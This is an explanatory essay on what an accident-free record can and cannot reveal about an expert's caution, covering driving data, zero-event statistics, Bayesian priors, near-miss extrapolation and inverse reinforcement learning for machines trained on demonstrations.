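# Separating an expert's caution from luck when inferring safety margins from outcomes

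## What an accident-free record can mean

People who train machines on human examples, or who insure or supervise skilled workers, often want to know how much risk an expert is willing to accept. An accident-free record is a series of trials by one expert in which the harm of interest never occurred. It is weak evidence of the expert's attitude to risk, because people with quite different attitudes can have such a record. Traffic-safety researchers, statisticians, decision theorists and computer scientists have all worked on parts of this problem.

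Suppose two drivers have each followed a lead car on many trips, and neither has crashed. One driver's accident rate, the true probability of an accident per trip given how and where they drive, is 1 in 1,000, and the other's is 1 in 10,000. An observer with only their records cannot tell the drivers apart.

These rates are realistic. US drivers averaged 2.44 driving trips a day in 2024, or about 890 a year, according to the AAA Foundation's *American Driving Survey*. At that rate, the riskier driver would crash roughly once every 13 or 14 months and the safer one roughly once every 11 years. The safer driver is therefore close to the US average, which *How you can reduce your risk* (Evans, 2004) puts at one crash per 11.7 years. The riskier driver crashes about ten times as often as average, but would still drive about ten thousand miles between crashes, according to Science Serving Society's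 *Driver Performance* (1991). We should therefore expect either driver to go a few months without a crash.

### Five explanations

An accident-free record can come from caution, skill, a safe environment, luck, or a pessimistic belief that happened to produce wide margins. Usually several of these contribute, but any one could be enough.

Caution is how much an expert will give up to reduce what they believe is the probability of harm by a given amount. A cautious driver judges the danger about right and still accepts a delay to stay farther back. The gap to the car ahead is the driver's safety margin, which is any distance, time or spare capacity an expert keeps between normal operation and an accident. Evans calculates that following at 2 seconds instead of half a second delays arrival by 1.5 seconds, plus about 2 seconds for each car that cuts in.

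Drivers differ in how closely they follow the car ahead, and the difference shows slightly in their accident records. Evans and Wasielewski (1982), in *Do Accident-Involved Drivers Exhibit Riskier Everyday Driving Behaviour?*, matched the following gaps of 2,576 drivers on a Michigan freeway to their accident histories. Drivers who had been in accidents were more likely to follow at under one second. In the 1978 Michigan figures that Evans gives, 27.3% of drivers with a police-reported crash in a seven-year period followed that closely, compared with 23.3% of drivers without one.

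Some of those tailgaters may have been skilled enough to avoid crashing. *Driver behavior* (Evans, 2004) distinguishes what a driver can do from what the driver actually does, and the best evidence that skill by itself lowers crash rates comes from people who had little choice about how they drove. Helsinki bus and streetcar drivers worked to fixed schedules, and in a study spanning 1947 to 1973 their crash rates correlated strongly with their scores on performance tests. A study of Calgary bus drivers had a similar result. A British study found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant, according to the review in Science Serving Society's *Driver Behavior* (1991).

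Ordinary drivers, however, set their own pace and can use extra skill to drive faster. Williams and O'Neill (1974), in *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*, compared holders of US racing licences with other drivers of the same age and sex in three states. The racers had more crashes per driver in every state. They also drove more, but that explains only part of the difference. The comparison cannot show whether skill made them bolder or racing attracted bold people. Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, had similarly argued that when better brakes shorten the stopping distance, the driver soon learns the new distance and keeps the same relative margin. Skill can produce a clean record, but a driver's skill is not evidence of caution.

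An accident-free record can also be due entirely to the environment. If the lead car never brakes hard, a driver can tailgate it for years. *How Much Is Too Much?* (2025) acknowledges that headway (the time gap between two cars) has a known weakness as a measure of danger, because it ignores what the lead vehicle does. Researchers who compare driverless cars with human drivers have had to address the role of the environment, since a low crash count might only reflect quiet streets. In 2024 Kusano and colleagues corrected their human benchmark for road type, vehicle type and underreporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that, over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars still had police-reported crash rates 55% lower and injury crash rates 80% lower than the benchmark. Di Lillo and colleagues compared insurance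 claims at the zip code level. All such studies need the operator's mileage, which not every operator publishes, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types once a crash has happened, which doesn't measure how often the cars crash.

A fourth driver keeps a wide gap because their belief, the probability they assign to an accident, is too high. Even someone of ordinary caution will hang back if they think the lead car is ten times more likely to brake hard than it is. Learners may be like this. According to Science Serving Society, fear is substantial in the early stages of driving and fades as skill grows. Licensed drivers seem mostly to make the opposite error. Evans describes an experiment in which students ranked their own safety against that of everyone else in the room, and 88% of the US group and 77% of the Swedish group placed themselves above the median.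 Pessimism is probably the rarest of the five explanations on the road, but a clean record doesn't rule it out.

That leaves luck, the difference between what happened and what was probable given the choice made. Evans, who had studied crashes for a career without ever being in one, conceded that this fact alone could not show whether he knew how to avoid them or had "merely been lucky". (The chance that a random driver has at least one crash in 48 years is 98.4%, so luck alone would have had to stretch a long way.)

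Surgery offers a cleaner test. In *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery*, Dimick and Welch identified US hospitals that had no deaths from a given operation from 1997 to 1999, then compared their mortality in 2000 with that of other hospitals. For four of the five operations, the difference was not statistically significant. One of these was heart bypass surgery, where mortality was 4.0% against 5.0% at other hospitals. For removal of pancreatic cancer, mortality was higher, at 11.2% against 8.7%. The hospitals' advantage mostly did not carry over into the fourth year, as it should have if their clean records had come mainly from better surgery or easier patients.

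People can even mistake luck for a safety margin. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his 1986 appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how hot gas had eroded the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the seal's radius. A test had shown that a seal failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode. They were already failing, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so the safe flights were not evidence of a margin.

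### From caution to outcome

The five explanations enter at different points in one chain of causes. The driver's caution and beliefs together determine the choice, which in the example is the gap. That choice, the environment and the driver's skill determine the accident rate. Given that rate, chance determines whether an accident happens on each trip.

The rows below use invented numbers. In the top row, the lucky driver keeps a short gap. The lead car brakes hard on 1 trip in 100, and the driver fails to stop in time on 1 in 10 of those occasions, so the accident rate is 1 in 1,000 trips. Each of the other rows changes one thing about that driver or the road.

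| What explains the clean record | Hard braking the driver expects | Gap | Actual hard braking | Failures to stop | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 1 trip in 100 | short | 1 trip in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Caution | 1 trip in 100 | long | 1 trip in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Pessimistic belief | 1 trip in 10 | long | 1 trip in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Skill | 1 trip in 100 | short | 1 trip in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
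| Safe environment | 1 trip in 100 | short | 1 trip in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

Caution, pessimism, skill and a safe road all lower the accident rate. Luck does not change the rate, so a lucky record is no reason to expect the next thousand trips to go as well. Even someone who knew that a driver's rate was 1 in 10,000 would not know which of the four causes explained it, though measuring the gap would narrow them to two.

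What we can learn from evidence depends on where it falls in the chain leading to an outcome. Accident counts and insurance claims come at the end, after skill, environment and chance have all had their effect. Near misses, in which chance or a late correction prevented an accident, are also evidence about the accident rate and are more common than accidents. Demonstrations (recorded sequences of situations and the actions an expert took in them), the actions an expert avoids and the insurance a person buys are all evidence of the choice itself. They don't contain the noise of outcomes, but a choice already combines caution and belief. Evaluators are supposed to rate the choice too, but they often do so after learning the outcome, which shifts their ratings. The logs of supervised AI systems include both the system's actions and the moments when a person stepped in, so they mix the supervisor's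 caution with the system's.

Other studies measure how a choice changes the accident rate. In Adelaide, researchers reconstructed the speeds of cars in injury crashes and compared them with the speeds of other cars at the same places and times of day. Evans reports that on roads with a 60 km/h limit, the risk of such a crash at 80 km/h was 30 times the risk at the limit. An analyst can use a result like this to estimate a driver's accident rate from an observed choice, without waiting for a crash. The estimate is rough because people who choose to drive fast may differ in other ways, and some people drive slowly because they are tired or see badly.

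Each uneventful trip also gives a tailgater another reason to think tailgating is safe, which is why Evans calls experience a "false educator". Near misses might correct this impression, but according to Science Serving Society, even a driver with ten times the average crash rate has too few of them to learn which actions are dangerous. A lucky driver can therefore become optimistic and follow even more closely.

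### Risk attitudes and decision processes

Judging how cautious a driver is requires a standard of comparison, and decision theorists usually start from expected value, the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. A risk-neutral person considers only expected value, while a risk-averse person will give up some of it for more certainty. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates the difference with two people choosing between an exciting restaurant and a dull one. Both value the exciting one more than twice as much as the dull one, and both think the chance of getting a table there is about 50%. One tries for it and the other books the dull one. Since they have the same values and beliefs, their choices differ because of their attitudes to risk.

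The gap can be wide because a bet's possible outcomes are far apart. A coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 has an expected value of 4.5, and so does one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between them, but most people are not.

Caution is risk aversion applied to harm, but a risk-neutral driver also keeps some distance from the car ahead. Suppose a crash costs $10,000, and a longer gap cuts the accident rate from 1 in 1,000 trips to 1 in 10,000. The longer gap then saves an average of $9 per trip. A risk-neutral driver will accept up to $9 worth of delay to get it, and a risk-averse driver will accept more. To tell from a long gap which kind of driver chose it, an observer must also know what the delay costs, what the driver thinks a crash would cost, and how likely the driver thinks a crash is.

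Driving is a long series of such choices, each affecting the next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes. A state, s, describes the situation at one moment, such as the two cars' speeds and the distance between them. An action, a, is something the driver can do in that state, such as braking or holding speed. The reward r(s, a) is the immediate payoff, and the transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ comes next. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

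Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations to infer what a decision maker was trying to achieve, normally in the form of a reward. This reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and searches for a good policy. Ng and Russell introduced IRL in 2000, and by 2024 Google researchers had applied it to 110 million trips to learn which routes travellers prefer. The simpler alternative is behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's policy directly without inferring its goal.

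The standard model assumes that the driver maximises an expected sum of rewards. It has no separate place for risk attitude, so a driver's aversion to risk will look like a very large penalty for crashing. Risk-sensitive IRL infers the risk attitude as well. Analysts also commonly assume that the driver's beliefs match the true transition probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. This rules out a pessimistic driver from the start. Even with these assumptions, several rewards can lead to the same best policy, so demonstrations alone cannot identify the right one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this difficulty as inherent in the problem.

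### Copying the expert

Whether a clean record reflects caution or luck matters more when a machine takes over the driving than when the only aim is to predict how the same driver will behave on the same road. Suppose engineers train a system on the lucky driver, take the clean record as proof of caution, and estimate in their safety case that the copied gap will lead to 1 accident in 10,000 trips. The machine copies the driver's short gap but not the luck, so if it is exactly as skilled and uses the same roads, its true rate is 1 in 1,000. Over a million trips, the engineers should expect about 1,000 accidents when they planned for only 100.

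Copying a skilled driver's short gap is safe only if the machine can react and brake as well as the driver did. A gap that worked on gentle roads may fail on others. Rawat and Rust show that rewards which explain the demonstrations equally well can prescribe different behaviour once the transition probabilities change, so a reward that perfectly explains driving on the old roads may prescribe the wrong behaviour on new ones. But a correctly inferred reward can still work in new conditions where a copied policy fails. In a 2018 experiment that they cite, Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a four-legged robot "ant" after training. An agent trained to imitate the expert failed completely, while one with a reward designed to be portable found a new way to crawl.

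Mistaking pessimism for caution does a different kind of harm. If the machine copies the driver's wide gap, it will be safe and a little slow. But if it infers a reward by assuming the driver's beliefs were accurate, it will penalize crashing far too heavily. When it combines that penalty with its own, better estimates of the danger, it will give up much more speed for safety than the driver would have wanted, on every road it uses.

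## What a run without accidents says about the accident rate

An accident-free record puts a ceiling on the accident rate, though often a high one. Suppose a driver has the same probability p of an accident on every trip, and the trips are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of finishing one trip safely is 1 − p, and the chance of finishing n trips safely is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the ceiling at the rate that would give the driver only a 5% chance of a clean record:

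(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. For 500 trips without an accident, it gives 3/500, or 0.6%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced doctors to the rule in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), applying it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in these series lost a limb or died from a blood-vessel injury. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

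### What the bound leaves open

The 0.6% bound means that a driver with a higher accident rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the driver's rate is under 0.6%, because that probability also depends on how common drivers with higher rates were to begin with. The bound is also not an estimate of the driver's rate. The two drivers in the earlier example have rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, both far below 0.6%, and a longer accident-free record would lower the bound even if neither drove any differently.

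The bound also covers only the harm that someone counted. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the combined probability of all the kinds of failure that testers have never seen, and that bound stays valid however often they check it.

People often want a best guess of the accident rate instead of a ceiling, but dividing accidents by trips gives zero, which is hard to believe. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n), where n is the number of trips. This approximates the estimate that keeps the largest expected error as small as possible. For 500 trips it gives 0.08%. In one of their examples, a hospital changed its treatment of sepsis and then had no preventable deaths among 50 patients, against a national rate of 1 in 100. The formula gives 0.8%, which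 they take as a sign of improvement, but a hospital with exactly the national rate would have had a 61% chance of no such deaths, so the evidence is very weak.

### How the prior changes the answer

Bayesian statisticians start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible accident rates before they see the record. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which works roughly as if the analyst had seen *a* accidents in *a* + *b* trips. After *n* trips without an accident, the distribution becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), with a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The numerator comes entirely from the prior because the record contains no accidents.

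The table shows what three priors imply after 500 clean trips.

| Prior | Like having already seen | Mean rate after 500 clean trips | Rate with a 5% chance of being too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 accident in 2 trips | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | half an accident in 1 trip | 0.10% | 0.38% |
| Close to the US average, Beta(0.1, 999.9) | a tenth of an accident in 1,000 trips | 0.007% | 0.04% |

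The uniform and Jeffreys priors, which analysts use to express ignorance, both put half their probability on accident rates above 50%, an absurd assumption for a licensed driver. For the same record, the prior based on the US average gives a mean accident rate about thirty times lower than the uniform prior does.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* for using such background knowledge openly. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 167 patients receive a new X-ray contrast agent and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8%. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients. Someone who expects the new one to be similar, and is 95% sure its rate is below 0.75%, ends up with a mean of 0.022% and a ceiling of 0.11%. Whether those estimates are right depends on how closely the new agent resembles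 the old one, which the data from 167 patients can't show.

They also show that a deliberately high estimate of a test's false-positive rate can backfire by making the disease look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disease was 1.8% if the false-positive rate was at the rule-of-three ceiling, and 5.3% if it was at the rate they thought most reasonable.

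The same thing can happen when engineers infer an acceptable risk level from a record without accidents. It is prudent to assume an accident rate of 0.6% when deciding whether to trust the driver. But if the engineers treat 0.6% as the risk the driver was willing to take, and let a machine take the same risk, they will allow 60 times the safer driver's actual accident rate.

### Telling two drivers apart

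The inference is easier if the driver must be one of two known kinds. The riskier kind has an accident on 1 in 1,000 trips, so the chance of 500 trips without one is 0.999^500, or 61%. For the safer kind, at 1 in 10,000, the chance is 95%. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.64, and multiplying the prior odds that the driver is the riskier kind by this ratio gives the new odds. If an observer starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, the probability that the driver is the riskier kind falls only from 50% to 39%.

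For odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the safer driver, the observer needs

n = ln 20 / ln(0.9999/0.999) ≈ 3,330 clean trips,

or almost four years of average US driving. One accident would count for much more than a few months without any. A record of 500 trips with a single accident favours the riskier driver by more than 6 to 1.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this arithmetic for safety tests in which an AI model produces no harmful outputs. Suppose an unsafe model produces them twice as often as an acceptable one. If the unsafe model's rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of about 14. At 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. If the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts shift the odds by less than a factor of two.

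Larger tests are therefore a poor way to learn about rare harms, and Kaur recommends tests on which safe and unsafe systems behave very differently. Drivers can be tested this way too. In the earlier example, the lead car brakes hard on only 1 trip in 100, so the 3,330 trips include about 33 episodes of hard braking, which provide nearly all the information. Testers could stage 32 of these on a track in an afternoon and get the same 20 to 1 odds, provided the drivers kept their usual gaps while being watched.

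### Survivors

Clean records mislead more when people choose experts because of them. Suppose 500 drivers of each kind start driving, and each retires at their first accident. After 500 trips each, about 303 of the riskier drivers and 476 of the safer ones still have clean records. A company that hires only from this group will get a riskier driver 39% of the time.

Pooling the records of the 779 accident-free drivers makes the estimate worse. They have about 390,000 clean trips, for which the rule of three gives a ceiling of 1 accident in 130,000 trips. Their true average rate is about 1 in 2,200. Over the next 500 trips, about 119 of the riskier drivers and 23 of the safer ones will have an accident. The ceiling is wrong because the pool excludes the 221 drivers who crashed, and including them would give a sensible answer. Dimick and Welch's zero-death hospitals went through the same kind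 of selection.

### Driving to a proof of safety

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used the same equation to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting p to that rate and solving for n gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the required distances are shorter, at 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash.

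These distances are minimums because they assume no accidents. The fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to show with reasonable reliability that its death rate is 20% below that of human drivers. The human rate would also change during that time, and has already fallen from 1.73 in 1994. Fleets have since grown beyond the assumed 100 cars, and by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles, which is far above the minimum for injuries and crashes but well below the minimum for deaths.

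Prior knowledge can reduce the number of miles a car must drive without a death to show that it is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider an assessor who is 90% sure, before any road tests, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor has no view about how the other 10% is spread, so the method assumes the worst case and puts all of it just above the human rate. The assessor is then again comparing two drivers. The odds in favor of the safer one start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who begins only 10% sure needs 476 million, more than the RAND calculation requires. How far the lower figure can be trusted depends on the evidence for the 90%.

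### When trips are not independent or conditions change

Accidents may cluster, for example on icy days, and a clean record is then weaker evidence because it may contain only good days. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If the overall failure rate is x, the chance of n clean trials is

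(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1)

When λ equals x, the trials are independent and this reduces to (1 − x)^n. When λ is one half, the riskier driver's chance of 500 clean trips rises from 61% to 78%, and the ceiling from the rule of three roughly doubles, to 1.2%. When λ is 1, the chance is 99.9% however long the record is, so the observer learns nothing from extra clean trips.

Salako and Zhao then ask how confident a sceptical assessor should be that the system is safe, if the assessor gives clustering a 5% probability and assumes its most damaging form. Confidence rises with each clean test at first, but after enough of them it starts to fall and eventually approaches zero. A very long clean run begins to suggest that the tests are too easy or that nobody is detecting the failures. This is a worst case, and an assessor who can rule out clustering avoids it. When failures do occur,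 *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that consecutive failures require more testing afterwards than isolated ones.

A change of conditions can be just as damaging. A tailgater who moves from the safe roads in the earlier example to the ordinary ones has ten times the accident rate, and nothing in the old record shows this. Zhao and colleagues' method can calculate how much more evidence this kind of doubt requires. If the assessor of the car with 69 million clean miles in one city is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous for it, the car needs about 19 million more clean miles in the second city before the assessor can make the same claim there. At 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in the first city, because the assessor's strong initial confidence applied only to the first.

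### Near misses and measured margins

How much near misses add to the evidence from a clean record depends on how common they are. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study recorded people's ordinary driving with video and sensors. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) used its data in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*. They defined a near-crash as any event that someone escaped only by a rapid manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits. Near-crashes were roughly 10 to 15 times as common as crashes.

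If every driver had exactly ten near misses per accident, the riskier driver would have a near miss every 100 trips and the safer driver one every 1,000. A record of 500 trips without a near miss would then favour the safer driver by about 90 to 1, and about 330 such trips would be enough for odds of 20 to 1. The wait for those odds would fall from almost four years to less than five months.

Measured margins add still more, because they show how near each near miss came. A common measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, explain how extreme value theory, the statistics of the tails of distributions, turns such measurements into a crash rate. The analyst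 takes the shortest time to collision in each encounter and reverses its sign, so that higher values are more dangerous and zero is a crash. The next step is to choose a threshold u and fit a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the encounters beyond it. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ. Extending it to zero gives the probability that an encounter beyond the threshold ends in a crash:

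(1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Multiplying this by the frequency of such encounters gives the crash rate.

The extrapolation is sensitive to small changes in ξ. Suppose a driver comes within 1.5 seconds of a collision on 1 trip in 10, so u is −1.5, and σ is 0.3 seconds. If ξ is −0.1, the crash rate is about 1 in 10,000 trips. If ξ is very close to zero, the rate is about 1 in 1,500, and if ξ is −0.2, crashes are impossible. A record of 500 trips would contain about 50 of these encounters, giving a standard error of roughly 0.13 in ξ, which is too large to tell these cases apart. Analysts usually pool many drivers to get enough data, but this gives a crash rate for a junction or a fleet, not for one expert.

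Pooled estimates have done fairly well in tests. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) found that estimates from 250,000 km of driving were reasonable when compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. Liu and colleagues simulated morning traffic at five junctions in Leeds. Near misses from a machine-learning model of human driving gave predictions in line with police crash records, while those from a standard rule-based model gave no usable predictions. The machine-learning model also produced simulated crashes, but their number predicted the real crash rate poorly. More recent work, reviewed in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), has used near misses recorded by automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on major roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

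All these methods assume that near misses and crashes have the same causes. If they don't, extrapolating from the tail of the near-miss distribution does not predict crashes. Researchers still disagree about how strictly this assumption must hold. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) describes part of the debate as whether it is enough for near misses and crashes to support the same conclusions.

In the 100-Car data, each additional near-crash went with a 23% higher expected number of crashes for that driver, and Guo and colleagues found no contributing factor that appeared only in crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* also supports using near-crashes to model risk, specifically for high- and moderate-severity events. But the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with traffic density, road curvature and road surface, so near-crashes can't be converted to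 crashes at a fixed rate of ten to one.

In conflicts with a car ahead, the drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of the 14 crashes, and this difference is harder to dismiss. Guo and colleagues reply that reacting is not a risk factor and only determines whether an event ends as a crash or a near-crash. Fourteen crashes is also a small sample. Even so, extreme value methods applied to the same recordings show a severe mismatch between near-crashes and crashes in which the driver hit the car in front.

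The mismatch matters when judging an expert's margin because a long gap and close attention protect a driver in different ways. The gap determines how long a driver can look away without hitting anything. Near-crashes, by definition, exclude the occasions when nobody reacted in time, so extrapolating from them will probably understate the accident rate of an inattentive driver more than that of an alert tailgater.

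## Why outcomes cannot separate caution from belief

Measuring a driver's gap does not show whether caution or pessimism explains it. The outcomes of the driver's trips do not show this either, because two drivers who keep the same gap on the same roads with the same skill will crash equally often, whatever their reasons.

The argument has three premises. The observer sees the driver's whole choice, knows the true probability of an accident given that choice, and knows everything the driver knew about how the trip would turn out. It follows that

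P(caution | choice, outcome) = P(caution | choice)

where the bar means "given". Someone who already knows the gap should not change their mind about the driver's caution on hearing whether the trip ended in a crash. Once the driver has settled on a gap, caution has no further effect on whether the lead car brakes or the driver stops in time. A crash is therefore equally probable for a cautious and an incautious driver at the same gap, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

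### A model of the gap

Suppose a driver chooses a gap of m metres, and each metre costs c dollars in delay. The driver believes that the probability of an accident would be b with no gap at all, and that a gap reduces it to b·e^(−km). A crash would cost L dollars. The driver's caution, w, is the weight they give to the expected loss from a crash. It is 1 for a risk-neutral driver and higher for a risk-averse one. The driver picks the gap that minimises

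cm + wLb·e^(−km)

Setting the derivative to zero gives c = kwLb·e^(−km). In other words, the driver adds distance until one more metre costs as much as the weighted risk it removes. Solving for m gives

m = (1/k) ln(kwLb/c)

The true accident rate depends on b0, the true value of b. At the chosen gap it is

b0·e^(−km) = (b0/b) × c/(kwL)

The table uses a cost of $1 per metre per trip, a cost of $10,000 per crash, a k of 0.1 (so every extra 10 metres cuts the risk by 63%) and a b0 of 0.05. These numbers are invented but reproduce the accident rates of the two drivers in the earlier examples.

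| Driver | Caution, w | Belief, b | Gap | Accident rate the driver expects | True accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.05 | 39.1 m | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cautious | 10 | 0.05 | 62.1 m | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Pessimistic | 1 | 0.5 | 62.1 m | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cautious but optimistic | 10 | 0.005 | 39.1 m | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The cautious driver and the pessimist keep the same gap because only the product of w and b appears in the formula. Observing unlimited trips would not tell them apart, because both have the same accident rate. Watching them in a hurry would not help either, because both would shorten the gap by 6.9 metres if delay mattered twice as much.

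The drivers do differ in the accident rate they expect, which is c/(kwL) and does not depend on b. This rate is the driver's acceptable risk level, the probability of an accident they will accept in exchange for the time they save. The pessimist accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000 but actually runs a tenth of that, while the cautious optimist accepts only 1 in 10,000 but runs ten times that. An engineer who takes the true accident rate as the acceptable risk level will make the machine too cautious in the first case and too dangerous in the second.

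### When outcomes are informative

Each premise can fail, and outcomes can then be evidence about caution. If the observer cannot see the gap, a crash suggests that it was short. A crash is ten times as probable for the ordinary driver as for the cautious one, so it moves even odds to 10 to 1 in favour of the ordinary driver. Trips without a crash move the odds the other way, but slowly, as the figure of 3,330 trips showed. Outcomes can also be evidence about caution if a camera records the gap but not how often the driver looks at a phone. Even then, a low accident rate does not distinguish the cautious driver from the pessimist.

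Some researchers distrust this kind of backward reasoning. In *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) accused Hershey and Baron, who had written about when such judgments are justified, of a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. That is the fallacy of arguing that because A leads to B, and B happened, A must have happened. Inferring a short gap from a crash avoids the fallacy as long as the observer compares how probable the crash was under each explanation and accounts for how common each kind of driver is.

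The second premise fails if the observer sees a gap of 62.1 metres but doesn't know how dangerous the road is. Suppose b0 could be either 0.05 or 0.5, and the observer assumes that the driver knows which. A driver who keeps this gap on the safer road must have a caution of 10, and crashes on 1 trip in 10,000. On the more dangerous road, the same gap implies a caution of 1 and a crash on 1 trip in 1,000. Starting from even odds, 500 clean trips raise the probability that the driver has a caution of 10 to 61%, while a single crash on its own would lower it to 9%. The crash makes the driver look less cautious because it suggests that the road is the more dangerous one, where a driver with a caution of only 1 would keep the same gap. These figures assume that the driver's belief about the road is correct. If the driver might instead be a pessimist on the safer road, clean trips are equally strong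 evidence for pessimism and for caution.

The third premise fails when the driver knows something the observer does not, which Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, call Actor Information. For example, the driver may know from often following a friend that the friend hardly ever brakes hard, so b is really 0.005 behind this car. A driver with a caution of 10 would then follow at 39.1 metres and crash on 1 trip in 10,000. The observer would mistake them for the ordinary driver, who crashes ten times as often at that distance. A very long crash-free record at a short gap is therefore some evidence that the driver is both well informed and cautious.

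Baron and Hershey slightly overstate the case when they say that outcomes can be evidence of what a decision maker knew but provide no evidence of the decision maker's utilities, meaning how much the person values each result. In the examples of the unknown road and the friend's car, the outcome changes the observer's estimate of the danger, which changes how much caution the gap implies. The outcome affects the inference about caution only through that estimate.

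### Measuring belief with bets

Philosophers had the same problem long before anyone tried to train machines on demonstrations. In his essay *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed measuring people's beliefs by their bets. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, sets out the method. It assumes that the person maximises expected utility and that we already know the utility, u, of each prize to them. We look for a sure payment that the person likes exactly as much as a bet that pays a good prize if event E happens and a bad prize if it doesn't. The probability they assign to E is then

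p(E) = [u(sure payment) − u(bad prize)] / [u(good prize) − u(bad prize)]

If the bet pays a dollar or nothing, and the person values money in proportion to its amount, p(E) is the highest price in dollars they would pay for the bet.

Neth illustrates the problem with two people, Alice and Bob, who both value money in this way and believe that a coin is fair. Alice will pay up to 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads. Bob dislikes risk and will pay only 10 cents. By Ramsey's method, we would conclude that Bob thinks the probability of heads is 10%, when he thinks it is 50%. Bob's price depends on both his belief and his attitude to risk, just as a driver's gap does.

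Bob might avoid risk because extra money matters less to him as he gets richer, but this cannot explain all aversion to risk. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No way of assigning utilities to sums of money makes both choices maximise expected utility.

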